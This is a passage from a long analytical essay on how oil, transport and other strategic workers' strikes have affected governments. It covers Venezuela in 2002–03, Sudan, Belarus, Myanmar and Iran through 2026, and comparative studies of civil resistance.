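Rodríguez called in retired oil workers, who knew the plant, to work alongside employees who had stayed or returned. Soldiers guarded the sites and escorted fuel lorries. The Paraguaná refinery restarted with 55% of its staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Venezuelan Oil Output Close to Normal After Strike*. Other companies operated some Venezuelan fields under contract, and PDVSA's strikers could not call out those companies' workers. Fletcher (2003) reported in *PDVSA workers oppose takeover of PDVSA by Chávez* that these fields supplied about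 half of what the country was still producing in early January.

Foreign governments helped mainly with fuel. Brazil sent a tanker with about 520,000 barrels of petrol, which arrived in late December, and Trinidad and Tobago also supplied some. Chávez asked Brazil for technicians too, but Venezuelans did most of the work of restarting the industry. Before the strike PDVSA had made 250,000 barrels of petrol a day for the home market, according to The New York Times' *Venezuela's Oil Industry and the Strike* (2003), so the Brazilian cargo covered only about two days of normal use. By early February replacement crews had brought production back up to 150,000 barrels a day, and the same cargo would have covered the remaining shortfall for about five days.

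The government and the strikers published rival output figures for months. The US Energy Information Administration's *Energy Situation Analysis Report* (2003) states that in June 2003 independent analysts agreed with the strikers' figures. The news agency IPS (2003) gives a far lower figure for the worst days of December than Fox News does. The estimates also differ in whether they count Venezuela's extra-heavy oil.

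| Date | Output (barrels a day) | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Before the strike | 3.1 million | The New York Times |
| Lowest point | 25,000 or 200,000 | IPS; Fox News |
| December 2002 average | 600,000 | MEED |
| About 10 January 2003 | 340,000 | Fletcher |
| Early February | 1.3 million (strikers) or 1.9 million (government) | The New York Times |
| Mid-March | About 2 million (strikers) or 3 million (government) | Los Angeles Times |
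| Early June | 2.6 million (strikers and analysts) or 2.8 million (government) | EIA |
| 2005 average | 2.6 million | GAO |

Even by the strikers' own figures, the government had restored more than a third of normal output within ten weeks. The rest of the general strike ended in the first days of February. Shops and factories had lost their Christmas trade, and many of their owners faced bankruptcy.

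### Why Chávez survived

Venezuela's output fell by at least 90% at the lowest point, about as far as Iran's had by January 1979. Like the Shah, Chávez had enough money to get through the first months. GAO puts the loss at about 2.3 million barrels a day over 63 days, or 145 million barrels. At $25 a barrel, a rough price for Venezuelan crude at the time, that oil was worth about $3.6 billion, and the country had more than $10 billion in foreign reserves. The government still had to cut its budget by 10% and restrict sales of dollars. (A minister later put the cost to PDVSA at $12.8 billion, which must include damage and output lost after the strike.)

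Lost revenue had not removed the Shah by January 1979 either, so something else must explain the different result. The most important difference was probably the army. In December 2002 its commander said that the military was "of one mind" in backing the government, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Oil factor could be tipping point in Venezuela* (2002). A dissident admiral called on the generals to ask Chávez to go, but they did not. Few of the officers most likely to rebel still commanded troops, because some had joined the coup in April and others had declared themselves in rebellion in a Caracas square in October. El Salvador's army was in a similar position in May 1944, after a failed revolt in April had removed disloyal officers. Martínez resigned anyway, whereas Chávez had held out during the April 2002 coup and returned to power.

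He also had supporters who would put up with a great deal. Polls gave him only about 30% approval, but that still meant millions of people, many in the poor districts around Caracas. They had come out for him in April and marched again during the strike. The Shah had no comparable support in the winter of 1978. Soldiers in Caracas faced two hostile crowds, and nobody could claim that the whole nation was on one side. Many shops in poorer areas stayed open, and public transport largely kept running. People queued for petrol and cooking gas for weeks, but the government could plausibly blame rich managers.

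Venezuela also kept its electricity supply during the strike. Hydroelectric dams provided most of it, and PDVSA's natural gas kept flowing to power stations, so the strike never stopped hospitals and water pumps as a power workers' strike could have.

Finally, people who disliked Chávez did not need to bring him down at once, because from August 2003, halfway through his term, the constitution let voters petition for a referendum to remove him. An officer or shopkeeper who was unsure about the strike could wait for the vote, a choice Iranians did not have.

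Imported petrol and the restart of oil production helped the government, but mostly because these other conditions gave them time to take effect. In early January, PDVSA's replacement crews were producing only about a twentieth of the country's normal output. A government with a wavering army might have fallen before output rose.

### The dismissals and their cost

PDVSA had dismissed 9,000 employees by 9 February and eventually dismissed about 18,000, nearly half of a workforce that IPS puts at 39,000. The strikers told GAO that they had planned to stay out for only two or three days, but that the government locked them out before they could return. If so, Chávez may have seen early on that the strike allowed him to take over a company he had failed to control. The dismissals also took away the opposition's strongest means of pressure, because the people who had stopped the oil no longer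 worked at PDVSA.

This reduced Venezuela's oil output. PDVSA's own production fell from about 2.4 million barrels a day in 2001 to 1.5 million in 2005, although foreign companies in the country offset nearly half of the loss. Late in 2003 a contractor who had once repaired 200 to 300 pumps a month told the Houston Chronicle (2003) that PDVSA had not called since February. Buyers complained of water in the crude. The number of active drilling rigs, which had averaged 66 in 2001, fell to 12 in January 2003 and had recovered to 60 by 2005.

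Experts who spoke to GAO blamed the loss of managers and engineers for much of the decline. They also said Venezuela had spent too little on maintaining its fields since the early 1990s, so some output would have been lost anyway. The strike's effect is clearest in the company's first year without its former staff, when workers still learning the job were restarting damaged or neglected wells.

A government that survives a strike can usually absorb such losses, at least if prices rise. Oil prices climbed through 2003 and 2004, and Chávez spent much of the revenue on clinics, schools and subsidised food in the districts that had supported him. In August 2004 he won the recall referendum with 59% of the vote.

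## Strikes in Sudan, Belarus, Myanmar and Iran, 2019 to 2026

After taking power in Sudan in a 1989 coup, Omar al-Bashir banned independent unions and dismissed thousands of railway workers, whose union had joined the general strike that ended military rule in 1964. He did this decades before the protests that removed him, whereas Hugo Chávez dismissed Venezuela's oil workers after they had struck. The governments of Belarus, Myanmar and Iran could also sack, evict or watch strategic workers when protests began.

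### Sudan, 2019

Protests over bread prices began in Sudan in December 2018, in the old railway town of Atbara and elsewhere. The government controlled the official unions, so the organisers were doctors, teachers, journalists and other professionals whose unofficial unions had formed the Sudanese Professionals Association. On 6 April 2019 huge crowds camped outside the army's headquarters in Khartoum. When security agents attacked them, some soldiers and junior officers fired back. The generals removed President Omar al-Bashir on 11 April, probably because they feared the army would split if he ordered it to disperse the crowds. Doctors had been on strike for months, but no general strike had yet stopped the economy, so Bashir fell mainly because his own forces turned against him.

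The largest strikes came afterwards, when the generals tried to keep power. On 28 and 29 May bank staff, dockers, airport and electricity workers and many civil servants joined a two-day general strike for civilian rule. On 3 June security forces, mostly from the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces (RSF), attacked the camp and killed more than 100 people. The generals also cut most internet access. In response, the association called another general strike from 9 June, which emptied much of Khartoum for three days, until an Ethiopian envoy got both sides to resume talks. After more huge marches on 30 June the generals agreed to share power, and in August the two sides signed a plan for a 39-month transition to elections. The strikes probably helped to win that deal, though the United States, Britain, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) also pressed the generals to accept it.

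The strikers had much less power over the generals' income. The army owned many companies, the RSF's commander had a gold business, and within two weeks of Bashir's fall Saudi Arabia and the UAE had promised $3 billion in aid. Under the deal, an officer would chair the ruling council first and a civilian later, but the generals kept the means to break it, as Poland's Communists had with their agreement in 1980. On 25 October 2021, shortly before a civilian was due to take over as chair, the army's commander, General Abdel Fattah al-Burhan, arrested the prime minister and dissolved the government. Unions called strikes again and large crowds marched, but the army and the RSF acted together and stayed in power. They went to war with each other in April 2023.

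### Belarus, 2020

Belarus's strikers worked in industries that earned much of the state's foreign currency. Alexander Lukashenko, president since 1994, claimed 80% of the vote in the election of 9 August 2020, and over the next few days police detained about 7,000 people and beat many of them. Within about a week, workers had stopped work at Belaruskali, which mined roughly a fifth of the world's potash, at the Grodno Azot fertiliser plant and at the Naftan oil refinery. On 17 August workers at a vehicle factory in Minsk shouted at Lukashenko to leave. But in most plants only some of the staff went on strike, often for a shift or a few hours, and the potash mines were soon operating almost normally.

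Few employees could risk going further. A presidential decree of 1999 had let employers move staff from permanent jobs to contracts of one to five years, and by 2020 roughly nine in ten workers had one. Managers could get rid of strikers by letting their contracts lapse. They dismissed others for absence, and police arrested members of the strike committees at Belaruskali and the Minsk Tractor Works. When staff at state television walked out, Russians took their places. Potash miners would have been much harder to replace, but too few ever stayed out for Lukashenko to need replacements.

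Sviatlana Tsikhanouskaya, the opposition candidate, who had fled to Lithuania, called a general strike to begin on 26 October. Students and small businesses responded more strongly than workers at the big plants, and Grodno Azot dismissed workers who took part. The riot police stayed loyal to Lukashenko, and Russia lent him $1.5 billion and offered police reinforcements, so even a larger strike might have failed. In 2022 the Supreme Court dissolved the independent unions.

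### Myanmar, from 2021

After Myanmar's army seized power on 1 February 2021, doctors and nurses stopped work, and hundreds of thousands of teachers, clerks, railway staff and other public employees joined them in what became the civil disobedience movement. Most railway workers walked out, and within weeks almost no trains ran. Many of the strikers lived in state housing and risked losing their homes, a risk most of Iran's oil strikers had not faced in the autumn of 1978. On 10 March soldiers and police surrounded a railway compound in Yangon, the largest city, and families had to leave with what they could carry.

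Electricity workers mostly kept the power on for homes and hospitals, but many of the staff who read meters and collected payments stopped work, and households refused to pay their bills. The junta lost much revenue and sent soldiers with the remaining staff to cut off people who would not pay. It also arrested strikers and dismissed thousands of public employees. Some trains later ran again under guard, but schools and hospitals remained badly short of staff, and blackouts grew longer.

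The generals could withstand this because they still earned money from offshore gas. Foreign companies, including France's Total, ran the fields, and most of the gas went by pipeline to Thailand. Gas was the junta's largest source of foreign currency, worth more than $1 billion a year, and the crews on the platforms kept working. Total argued that a shutdown would black out much of Yangon and expose its staff to forced labour. Several thousand soldiers and police deserted, but no large unit changed sides. Many protesters turned to armed resistance. By the end of 2025 the army had lost control of much of the country but still held the biggest cities.

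### Iran's divided oil workforce

Oil strikes helped the founders of the Islamic Republic take power, but the several uprisings against it since then have not brought a comparable stoppage. This is in large part because of who employs the workers. In an article for MERIP (2021), Mohammad Ali Kadivar, Peyman Jafari and two colleagues describe how the oil ministry gave more and more of its work to private contractors after the war with Iraq ended in 1988. The contractors hire people on temporary terms, without the benefits and legal protection that state employees have. By one estimate, the industry had 90,000 permanent workers and 160,000 others in 2011, while another estimate is that contract workers make up three-quarters of the total.

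This protects the government because contract workers can do less damage than permanent staff. Contract workers build new plants, lay pipes and do much of the maintenance, so when they stop, projects and repairs fall behind. Kadivar and his co-authors point out that the permanent staff at the wells and in the refineries' process units would have to strike to halt production quickly. In 1978, too, the Tehran refinery kept running while white-collar staff stayed in the control rooms, and Abadan's process workers were among the last to join the strike. The state now vets its permanent oil staff for political reliability and pays them well, according to *No end in sight for Iran's chronic energy problems* (2026), a column in The National by the energy consultant Robin Mills.

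Contractors can quickly end a worker's contract and blacklist strikers across other projects, according to *Why Iran's Oil Workers Have Not Struck*, from the Middle East Forum, a partisan American think tank hostile to Iran's government. The paper also describes a regional and ethnic division in which marginalised groups supply much of the contract labour in the oil provinces while vetted networks fill the senior posts.

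Mills and the Forum both suggest that Iran's rulers arranged the industry this way to prevent another 1978. Kadivar and his colleagues see the contracting as part of a worldwide turn to outsourcing and privatisation. It probably did begin that way, since Iran outsourced work in many industries where a strike would have posed little danger to the state. But cheaper labour can't explain why the state vets its control-room staff, and officials have since learned to use the division in the workforce.

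The state's budget also depends less on oil exports than the Shah's did. Oil exports paid for most of his government's spending, while *Sanctions without shock?* (2026), from the Dutch research institute Clingendael, puts oil export revenue at about a quarter of Iran's GDP and somewhat more of government revenue. A complete stoppage would still be very serious, but the state would keep a much larger share of its revenue than the Shah's government would have.

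### The strike campaign of 2021

On 19 June 2021, the day after Iran's presidential election, contract workers began the country's largest wave of oil strikes since 1978. About 10,000 joined at the start. By 11 July the strikes had spread to 102 sites in 39 counties, compared with 42 sites in 17 counties during a similar wave the year before. They were still going in their ninth week. The strikers wanted a minimum wage of 120 million rials a month (about $480), permanent contracts, safer work, ten days off for every 20 worked, and the right to form their own organisations.

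A new council coordinated the strikes across the country, which was difficult in an industry full of informers and security officers. At some sites, the workers invited officials to hear their demands at a mass meeting instead of sending representatives to an office. This probably protected the workers, since the authorities can arrest or buy off five delegates far more easily than a crowd.

The contract workers hoped that the permanent staff would join them. Permanent workers had protested in May over their own conditions and had threatened to protest again on 30 June. President Hassan Rouhani promised to fix the permanent workers' wages but said the contract workers' problem "has nothing to do with the oil industry." The oil ministry told the contract workers to take their demands to the contractors. Rouhani's government concentrated on the permanent staff because they could stop the flow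 of oil, and they stayed at work. The Shah's government had raised pay less selectively in 1978, and the rises had encouraged more strikes.

The contract workers were divided. The new council wanted them to stay on strike until all their demands were met, and to raise political demands. Another group, which had organised the 2020 strikes, limited its demands to wages and conditions because it thought more people would then dare to join. Some contractors offered higher pay, but the strike did not stop oil production.

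Kadivar and his co-authors argue that permanent workers will risk striking only when a mass movement gives them confidence, as it did in 1978. Protests over the death of Mahsa Amini, a young woman, in police custody spread to workers at Asaluyeh and Abadan in October 2022. Argus, an energy news agency, thought the workers' protests were unlikely to have significantly affected output or exports. A few months later, permanent oil workers said they would join a strike by contract workers, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Massive Strikes Sweep Iran's Oil Industry*. So the two groups are not always divided, but by then the government had largely suppressed the street protests.

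### When the employer can arrest the strikers

Plants at Asaluyeh, on the Gulf coast, process gas from South Pars, the Iranian part of the world's largest gas field. One of the main contractors there is Khatam al-Anbiya. It is the construction arm of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, the force responsible for protecting Iran's political system. Khatam al-Anbiya carries out and oversees projects for the National Iranian Oil Company, and its director recently said it had 430 projects, as The Media Line's *Fate of Protesting Workers Arrested by the IRGC Still Unknown* reports. Hundreds of private companies also work in the industry, so many oil workers do not deal directly with the Guards' businesses.

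Where the Guards are the contractor, a strike costs them money, and they have their own troops and intelligence service. The army that entered the Abadan refinery in 1978 had no commercial interest in it. Guards commanders would be defending their own position, as Cuba's officers were in 1935, and they have much more to lose from a successful strike than the Shah's generals did.

An essay in Jadaliyya, an online magazine about the Middle East, argues that strikers in places like South Pars have nobody to bargain with. One company may run the payroll and another hold the contract, while a security agency handles discipline. A manager can promise a raise without the authority to deliver it. Workers often get some of their unpaid wages, in instalments or for one group at a time, but hardly ever a settlement that covers the whole industry. According to the essay, this is because a binding agreement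 at one contractor would set a standard for others when sanctions have left the state with little money. Officials therefore treat a serious stoppage in oil or gas as a threat to national security. South Pars workers would struggle to identify who could sign an agreement, whereas Poland's strikers in 1980 could insist on a deputy prime minister who was able to sign for the government.

This account fits the arrests of 2026 better than the months before them. In the autumn of 2025, South Pars workers protested week after week. On 11 November, more than 3,000 people from 12 refinery units and nearby plants rallied, according to Iran International's *Thousands of Iran energy workers protest low pay, poor conditions* (2025). On 9 December, about 5,000 found the roads to the governor's office blocked and marched through Asaluyeh instead, chanting that contractors must be abolished, according to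 Radio Zamaneh's *Workers March in Asaluyeh, the Beating Heart of Iran's Energy Economy* (2025). Drop Site News' *Iranian Oil Workers Launch Historic Strike* reports that 15,000 took part in the weekly stoppages, a figure that may include people who stopped work without marching.

The government mostly ignored them. The strike came a few months after Israel and the United States had bombed Iran, and Alireza Mirghaffari, who led the largest union at the gas refineries, presented it as patriotic. A labour activist told Drop Site that this had given the workers a "safety zone". Security forces had arrested South Pars strikers in earlier years, so the workers were never very safe. But the authorities seem to have tolerated large stoppages that were about pay and unconnected to a wider revolt.

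### Did oil workers strike in January 2026?

That changed after a fall in the currency set off protests across Iran at the end of December 2025. On 7 January 2026, South Pars workers joined the protests and began strikes at several energy sites, according to Jadaliyya. *Oil prices rise as bloody crackdown on Iran protests suggests Tehran fears* (Ma, 2026) also reported a strike at a large refining and petrochemical complex. Security forces killed thousands of protesters, most of them on 8 and 9 January. On 10 January Reza Pahlavi, the late Shah's son, called from exile for a nationwide strike by workers in oil, gas, energy and transport.

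By then the government had cut off the internet. The contract workers' council published its statements on the messaging service Telegram, so workers in Asaluyeh could no longer easily learn whether those in Abadan or Ahwaz were on strike. Poland's generals had cut off telephone service in December 1981 for the same reason. The shutdown also makes the strikes hard to count, because a stoppage at a remote plant could begin and end without outsiders hearing of it.

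The Guards arrested strikers and held them at Asaluyeh in warehouses belonging to their employer, the contractor Khatam al-Anbiya. The Media Line, citing a workers' spokesperson, reported that about 200 were still there in mid-February, with little food or water during the day and no contact with their families.

Several commentators nevertheless concluded that the oil workers had not struck. The Middle East Forum used that as its headline, though its text allows for "isolated stoppages". Javier Blas, a Bloomberg columnist, thought that a shutdown of the industry was unlikely, in The Star's *Iran's real oil risk is labour strikes, not bombs*. He pointed to the Guards' control, the tight security in the main oil provinces and the contract workers' poor finances. (Blas dates the collapse of Iran's oil output in 1978 to the middle of that year, but it came in the autumn.)

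These views are compatible with the reports from South Pars, because a few hundred or even a few thousand contract workers can stop work at a gas complex without affecting the oil fields of Khuzestan. DW, the German broadcaster, could not establish whether the unrest had reached Khuzestan.

The output figures also suggest that there was no large oil strike. Iran produced 3.129 million barrels of crude a day in January, according to SHANA's *OPEC crude production falls by 135,000 barrels per day in January* (2026). SHANA is the oil ministry's news agency, but the figures come from OPEC, which takes them from outside sources. Output was about 81,000 barrels a day (2.5%) lower than in December, though SHANA prints the fall as 81 barrels, evidently by mistake. In the autumn of 1978, Iran's output had fallen by around five million barrels a day.

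Strikes may have caused some of this small fall, but there are better explanations. A Reuters survey in SweetCrudeReports mentioned American sanctions and found that Iranian supply "fell further", which implies that the decline had started earlier. The IEA's *Oil Market Report* (2026) attributed that month's drop in world supply to North American weather and to problems in Kazakhstan, Russia and Venezuela, without naming Iran. China had also been buying less Iranian oil.

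Crude oil figures leave out natural gas, which is most of what South Pars produces, so they would not show a fall in its gas output. But a long midwinter stoppage there would have cut heating and electricity in much of the country, and The Media Line reported that workers in Asaluyeh continued production. Strikes probably did take place at South Pars but were too short, or involved too few control-room workers, to stop much gas production.

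Even a complete stoppage in the oil fields would have taken time to hurt the treasury. Reuters' *Iranian oil stored on water hits record high* (2026) reported that Iran had a record 166 million barrels on tankers in the second week of January, equal to about 50 days of output. Mills puts exports in 2025 at 1.74 million barrels a day. At that rate the oil at sea would have lasted 95 days, until mid-April. The usable reserve was smaller, because some of the oil was already on its way to buyers and some had not found a buyer, but the Shah had no comparable reserve when Kharg Island stopped loading.

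The commentators disagree about pay. The Forum and Mills both say that even contract workers earn more than the average Iranian, and the Forum adds that the state has prioritised paying oil workers on time. The Media Line reports that South Pars workers without permanent jobs earn about $125 a month on average, and that some had gone months without pay. Skilled welders and day labourers may earn very different amounts, which would explain part of the gap. But the Forum's claim of punctual pay is hard to reconcile with years of strikes over unpaid wages. Fear of dismissal and arrest better explains why contract workers hesitate to strike, while good pay may well keep the permanent staff at work.

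The January protests were also too short to test whether permanent workers would join a mass movement. In 1978, protests had been going on for nine months before workers at the Abadan refinery went on strike. In 2026, the government crushed the protests about two weeks after they began. There were a few signs that it could not rely on all its forces. The Institute for the Study of War, an American think tank that Ma cites, noted reports that security forces in one city had refused to fire. The Guards' intelligence service said it was "dealing with possible acts of abandonment", and the government sent the Guards' ground forces against protesters, which it rarely does. But enough men obeyed that the government could kill thousands of people and retake the cities without needing machines to take their place.

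Workers at South Pars' Refinery No. 10 struck again on 4 and 5 February for their full overtime pay and better dormitories, according to *Iran* (2026), a report on the left-wing website Internationalist Standpoint. Less than a month after the killings, workers there were still willing to strike, but this group's demands were again about pay and conditions.

### War, blockade and the lorry drivers

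On 28 February the United States and Israel went to war with Iran. *Iran Says Strikes Hit Key South Pars Gas Field, Oil Facilities* (Sykes, 2026) reported that their aircraft later bombed the South Pars field and oil and petrochemical plants at Asaluyeh. DW reported that the bombing also damaged petrochemical plants at Mahshahr and Shiraz, bringing many of them to a standstill, and that a halt in steel production had sent thousands of workers home with no clear date for their return. Workers have no leverage over a plant that is already shut, and those who still had jobs could see how many people were waiting to replace them. Strikes had also looked like help for the enemy after Iraq's invasion in 1980.

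The US Navy then blockaded Iran's trade, and the blockade was still in place in November. It cut the state's income from oil, as a long strike by tanker loaders would, but the government was still in power nine months after the war began. This supports the conclusion from 1978–79 and from Venezuela that lost export revenue takes a long time to bring down a government whose soldiers obey it. The comparison is imperfect, because ministers can blame a blockade on a foreign enemy. Strikers can also withhold fuel inside the country, as Iran's oil workers did in 1978, and soldiers can see from a strike that other Iranians have stopped obeying.

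The Jerusalem Post's *Iranian rial hits record low as US blockade continues* put inflation at 128% and reported strikes and a worsening fuel crisis. On 22 November lorry drivers, who had also struck in 2018 and 2025, stopped work over diesel shortages, the cost of parts and low freight rates. One driver said that in a year the price of an oil change had risen from 20 million tomans (200 million rials) to 67 million, and the price of a tyre from 75 million to 210 million, according to Gooya News (2026), a Persian-language site. The official index for freight rates had just risen by 22.6%. The driver told the government's spokeswoman that if ministers could not fix things, they should step aside for someone who could.

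By the drivers' own count, the strike spread steadily. Their union listed 18 cities on the morning of 26 November, according to Iran International's *Iranian truckers' strike spreads to more cities on fifth day, union says* (2026), and 20 later that day. By 2 December the number had reached 30, according to *Truck Drivers' Strike continues in Tenth Day* (2026) by Free Them Now, a campaign for jailed Iranian workers. It is unclear how many drivers had stopped work in each city. Officials denied reports of the strike in its first days, according to *Iran's Truckers Defy Official Denials as Strikes Spread and Inflation Hits Record* (Galestan, 2026). Its publisher, the National Council of Resistance of Iran, is an exile group that wants to overthrow the government and has a strong motive to make protests look large.

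Lorry drivers are in some ways better placed to strike than contract oil workers. Many own their vehicles, so no contractor can dismiss them. Their costs are also so high that they may lose little by not working. In a video quoted by Free Them Now, one driver said he had earned 130 million tomans for hauling loads from Asaluyeh to Tabriz and back, and now had to spend half of it on oil, diesel and tyres. A long strike would soon affect food supplies and factories, especially while the blockade limits what can come by sea.

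But the government controls the drivers' fuel. They get diesel through electronic cards, and officials set each allowance partly by the distance driven. The strikers complained that officials at computers had cut these allowances without understanding the work. The state could use the same system to withhold fuel from drivers who refuse loads, without sending police. There is no clear evidence that it had done so by early December.

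The strike was still under way on 5 December, when teachers' associations backed the drivers, according to Taghati (2026) in *Iran's Teachers Back Nationwide Truckers' Strike as Parliamentary Pressure on Government Intensifies*, another article from the National Council of Resistance. The union's main demands were still about freight rates, fuel and costs. If the strike lasts, the government could use soldiers and army lorries to move food, as other governments have done, but the lorries would need the same scarce diesel and tyres.

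## What comparative studies find about workers in uprisings

Political scientists have compiled lists of both successful and failed uprisings to test whether rulers fall more often when workers take part. They include the failures because anyone who judges strikes by the famous ones will overestimate how effective strikes are. Far more people have heard of the Gdańsk strike of August 1980, for example, than of the general strike in Havana in April 1958, which failed within a day.

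### Soldiers who change sides

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2008), Stephan and Chenoweth compared violent and nonviolent campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or break away from a state. Nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. The dataset had 323 campaigns, according to the Weatherhead Center's *The Lasting Power of Nonviolent Resistance*. A later version includes 106 mainly nonviolent campaigns, as Chenoweth and Schock (2017) report.

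Stephan and Chenoweth also found in their regressions that a nonviolent campaign's odds of success were 46 times as high when some of the security forces defected. At that ratio, a campaign with a 10% chance of success without defections would have about an 84% chance with them.

The main weakness of this estimate is that soldiers defect so late. When Iran's generals declared the army neutral in February 1979, the government fell the same day, so the two were almost the same event. Soldiers also desert rulers they expect to fall. And if a strike works by persuading soldiers to defect, a regression that includes both will attribute the strike's effect to the defection.

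Other researchers have questioned the success rates. Dworschak (2023), in *Civil resistance in the streetlight*, repeated the analysis and found that the results were highly sensitive to missing campaigns and omitted causes. A movement that police crush in its first week may never be reported in newspapers, and so may be missing from the data. *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) adds campaigns from the nineteenth century and others that earlier lists had left out, and puts the nonviolent success rate at 48%. With about 100 campaigns, chance could shift the rate by ten percentage points either way, so 48% is not very different from 53%.

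Chenoweth reported in 2020 that nonviolent campaigns had succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% of the time in the decade after 2010. *Pillars of Protest*, a report for Norway's aid agency, Norad, also found that campaigns had become more frequent and their success rate had started to fall. Average peak participation dropped from 2.7% of the population in the 1990s to 1.3% after 2010. Chenoweth suspects that organisers rely too much on street demonstrations, which are easy to call at short notice but put little pressure on elites. In an interview with the Belfer Center, Chenoweth said that of about 550 mass mobilisations between 1900 and 2018, the vast majority of the nonviolent successes had combined demonstrations with other methods, such as limited or general strikes. To know whether the strikes helped, we would need to know how many of the failures included them.

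### Unions and industrial workers

Butcher, Gray and Mitchell (2017), in *Striking it Free?*, recorded whether national trade unions took part in successful and unsuccessful civil resistance campaigns. They expected unions to help because the state partly depends on their members' work, which gives them leverage, and because a national body with strong local branches is hard to destroy. Campaigns with national unions were more likely to succeed in the short term, less likely to fail, and more likely to lead to democracy. Larger campaigns also succeeded more often, but size made no reliable difference to the risk of failure or to later democracy.

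These results suggest that unions contribute more than the number of people they bring. But a national union federation may consist largely of teachers and clerks, so we cannot tell from its presence in a campaign whether anyone stopped the trains. The measure also misses strategic workers who have no national union. Iran's oil workers had only secret committees when they first struck in 1978, and Poland's shipyard workers won the right to an independent union by striking.

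In *Who Revolts?*, Dahlum, Knutsen and Wig (2019) recorded which social group, such as industrial workers, the urban middle classes or peasants, dominated each major anti-government movement between 1900 and 2006. They then compared what happened to democracy after different movements and in countries with no mass movement. In *We checked 100 years of protests in 150 countries* (2019), they report that movements dominated by industrial workers did better than all others at bringing about democracy. The result for workers held up well when they allowed for other explanations, while the evidence for middle-class movements was mixed.

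Labeling each movement by its dominant group obscures the role of the others. In Iran, merchants, clerics, students and oil workers all took part, and a researcher has to decide which of them dominated. Measuring success by democracy also doesn't capture whether the ruler fell, so the Iranian revolution counts as a failure although it removed the Shah.

Pinckney, Butcher and Braithwaite (2022), in *Organizations, Resistance, and Democracy*, used more detailed data, on 1,426 organisations that joined revolts in Africa between 1990 and 2015. For each country and year, they calculated what share of the active organisations were trade unions, professional associations or religious bodies. A higher share was associated with a higher democracy score two years later, even after they controlled for economic growth, oil wealth, elections, the leader's age and earlier levels of democracy. The association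 was much weaker for political parties. They think this is because unions seldom expect to govern, and so have a lasting interest in elections and limits on repression, whereas a party may lose interest in both once it is in office. In Zambia, the main union federation helped bring the opposition to power in 1991 under Frederick Chiluba, the federation's former leader, but his government soon turned against the federation.

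However, the study can't separate strategic workers from other groups, because it puts a miners' union in the same category as a bar association or a council of churches and gives each organisation equal weight. Most of its information came from news agencies, which are more likely to notice large and well-known groups.

### Workers may join because the government is weak

If workers wait to strike until a government looks weak, strikes will often come before its fall even if they do nothing to cause it. This is a problem for all these studies. In Democratic Audit's *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation*, the economist Toke Aidt raises the same problem about protest in general, since protest may cause democratisation or something else may cause both.

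An invented example shows how large the error could be. Suppose there are 100 uprisings, half against weak governments, which lose 80% of the time, and half against strong ones, which lose 20% of the time. Suppose also that strikes have no effect, but workers are much more likely to join an uprising against a weak government.

| | Workers join | Workers stay out |
|---|---|---|
| Weak government | 32 of 40 uprisings succeed | 8 of 10 succeed |
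| Strong government | 2 of 10 succeed | 8 of 40 succeed |
| All uprisings | 34 of 50 (68%) | 16 of 50 (32%) |

The apparent effect in the bottom row, where workers more than double the chance of success, disappears when weak governments are compared only with other weak ones and strong with strong. Researchers try to make this kind of comparison by controlling for growth or the age of the leader, but they can't measure everything that matters, such as whether a garrison's officers have started to doubt the president. Pinckney and colleagues acknowledge that unions and churches joining a revolt may be a sign that their long-standing bargain with the state has already broken down.

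Yearly data also obscure the order of events. The Russian railwaymen of October 1905 struck almost two weeks before the tsar gave way, while El Salvador's second railway stopped on the day Martínez resigned. A yearly dataset would record both strikes as transport workers taking part in a successful campaign.

Adaner Usmani, a sociologist, measured the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing, mining, construction and transport in dozens of countries over much of the modern period. In the Marxist Sociology Blog's *Democracy and the Class Struggle* (2019), he reports that countries tended to become more democratic as this share grew, while a strong landlord class held democracy back. Reverse causation is less of a worry with this measure because a government's sudden weakness, such as during a mutiny, could not quickly change how many people work in these industries.

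But countries that build railways and factories also tend to build schools, and educated people have led many revolts. Kurzman and Leahey (2004), in *Intellectuals and Democratization, 1905–1912 and 1989–1996*, found that countries where more adults had higher education moved further towards democracy in 1989–1996. Usmani also found that education helped, though he considers workers' capacity for disruption a stronger explanation. He measures that capacity by counting workers, which suits mass industries better than strategic ones. Iran's oil workers were only a small share of its workforce in the 1970s, so they would barely have affected his measure.

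Aidt and another economist, Peter Jensen, used a different method to study voting reform in Europe between 1820 and 1938. They used revolutions in other countries to measure the threat a government faced, since a rising in Paris could alarm ministers in Copenhagen even if Denmark's own government was no weaker. Governments were more likely to extend the vote after revolutions abroad. An equivalent for strikes is hard to find. Rising food prices, for instance, make strikes more likely but also turn the rest of the public against the government.

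A strike can be both a symptom of a government's weakness and a cause of its fall. Milošević was already in trouble when police backed away from Serbia's Kolubara miners in October 2000, but other people learned this partly from the miners. The statistics can't separate the two, so a detailed record of who decided what, and when, is often better evidence about a particular strike.

Selection can also make strikes look less effective than they are. A government that expects to lose may give in before anyone stops work. Vüllers and Schwarz's *The Power of Words*, a study of protests announced in Nepal between 2007 and 2010, found that announcements by unions tended to bring concessions in advance. Lindvall's *Union Density and Political Strikes* found that political strikes are most likely where about 35–40% of workers belong to unions. Governments probably negotiate with stronger unions and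 ignore weaker ones. If so, observed strikes leave out many of the threats that worked best, as well as the strikes that dictators prevented by banning unions or dismissing activists.

### General strikes in western Europe

Strikes are easier to count in democracies, where unions call them openly and governments rarely conceal them. In *Striking Concessions from Governments*, Hamann, Johnston and Kelly studied general strikes against government policies in 16 western European countries between 1980 and 2009. Unions called such strikes in 11 of those countries, and governments made concessions in more than 40% of cases.

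Writing for Good Authority (2017), the same three researchers put the success rate at 31% in the 1980s and 42% in the 2000s. They estimated that a strike against changes to state pensions had a 75% chance of winning concessions, compared with 12% for a strike against changes to labour law, which mainly affect union members and people in secure jobs. Governments also conceded 89% of the time in countries with fewer than five general strikes over the three decades, but only 33% of the time where strikes were more common. The researchers suggest that people tire of protest. Unions in countries with few strikes may also have struck only over issues on which they had wide support.

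Votes seem to explain much of this. A general strike was associated with an average loss of 2.2 percentage points for the governing party at the next election, and the loss was about three times as large when the strike came late in the government's term as when it came early. Conceding is riskier for a dictator, who may end up in prison after agreeing to free elections, than for a minister, who can drop a pensions bill and stay in office. These results are therefore good evidence about policy in democracies, but they provide very little evidence about when a regime will fall.

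### No separate estimate for energy and transport

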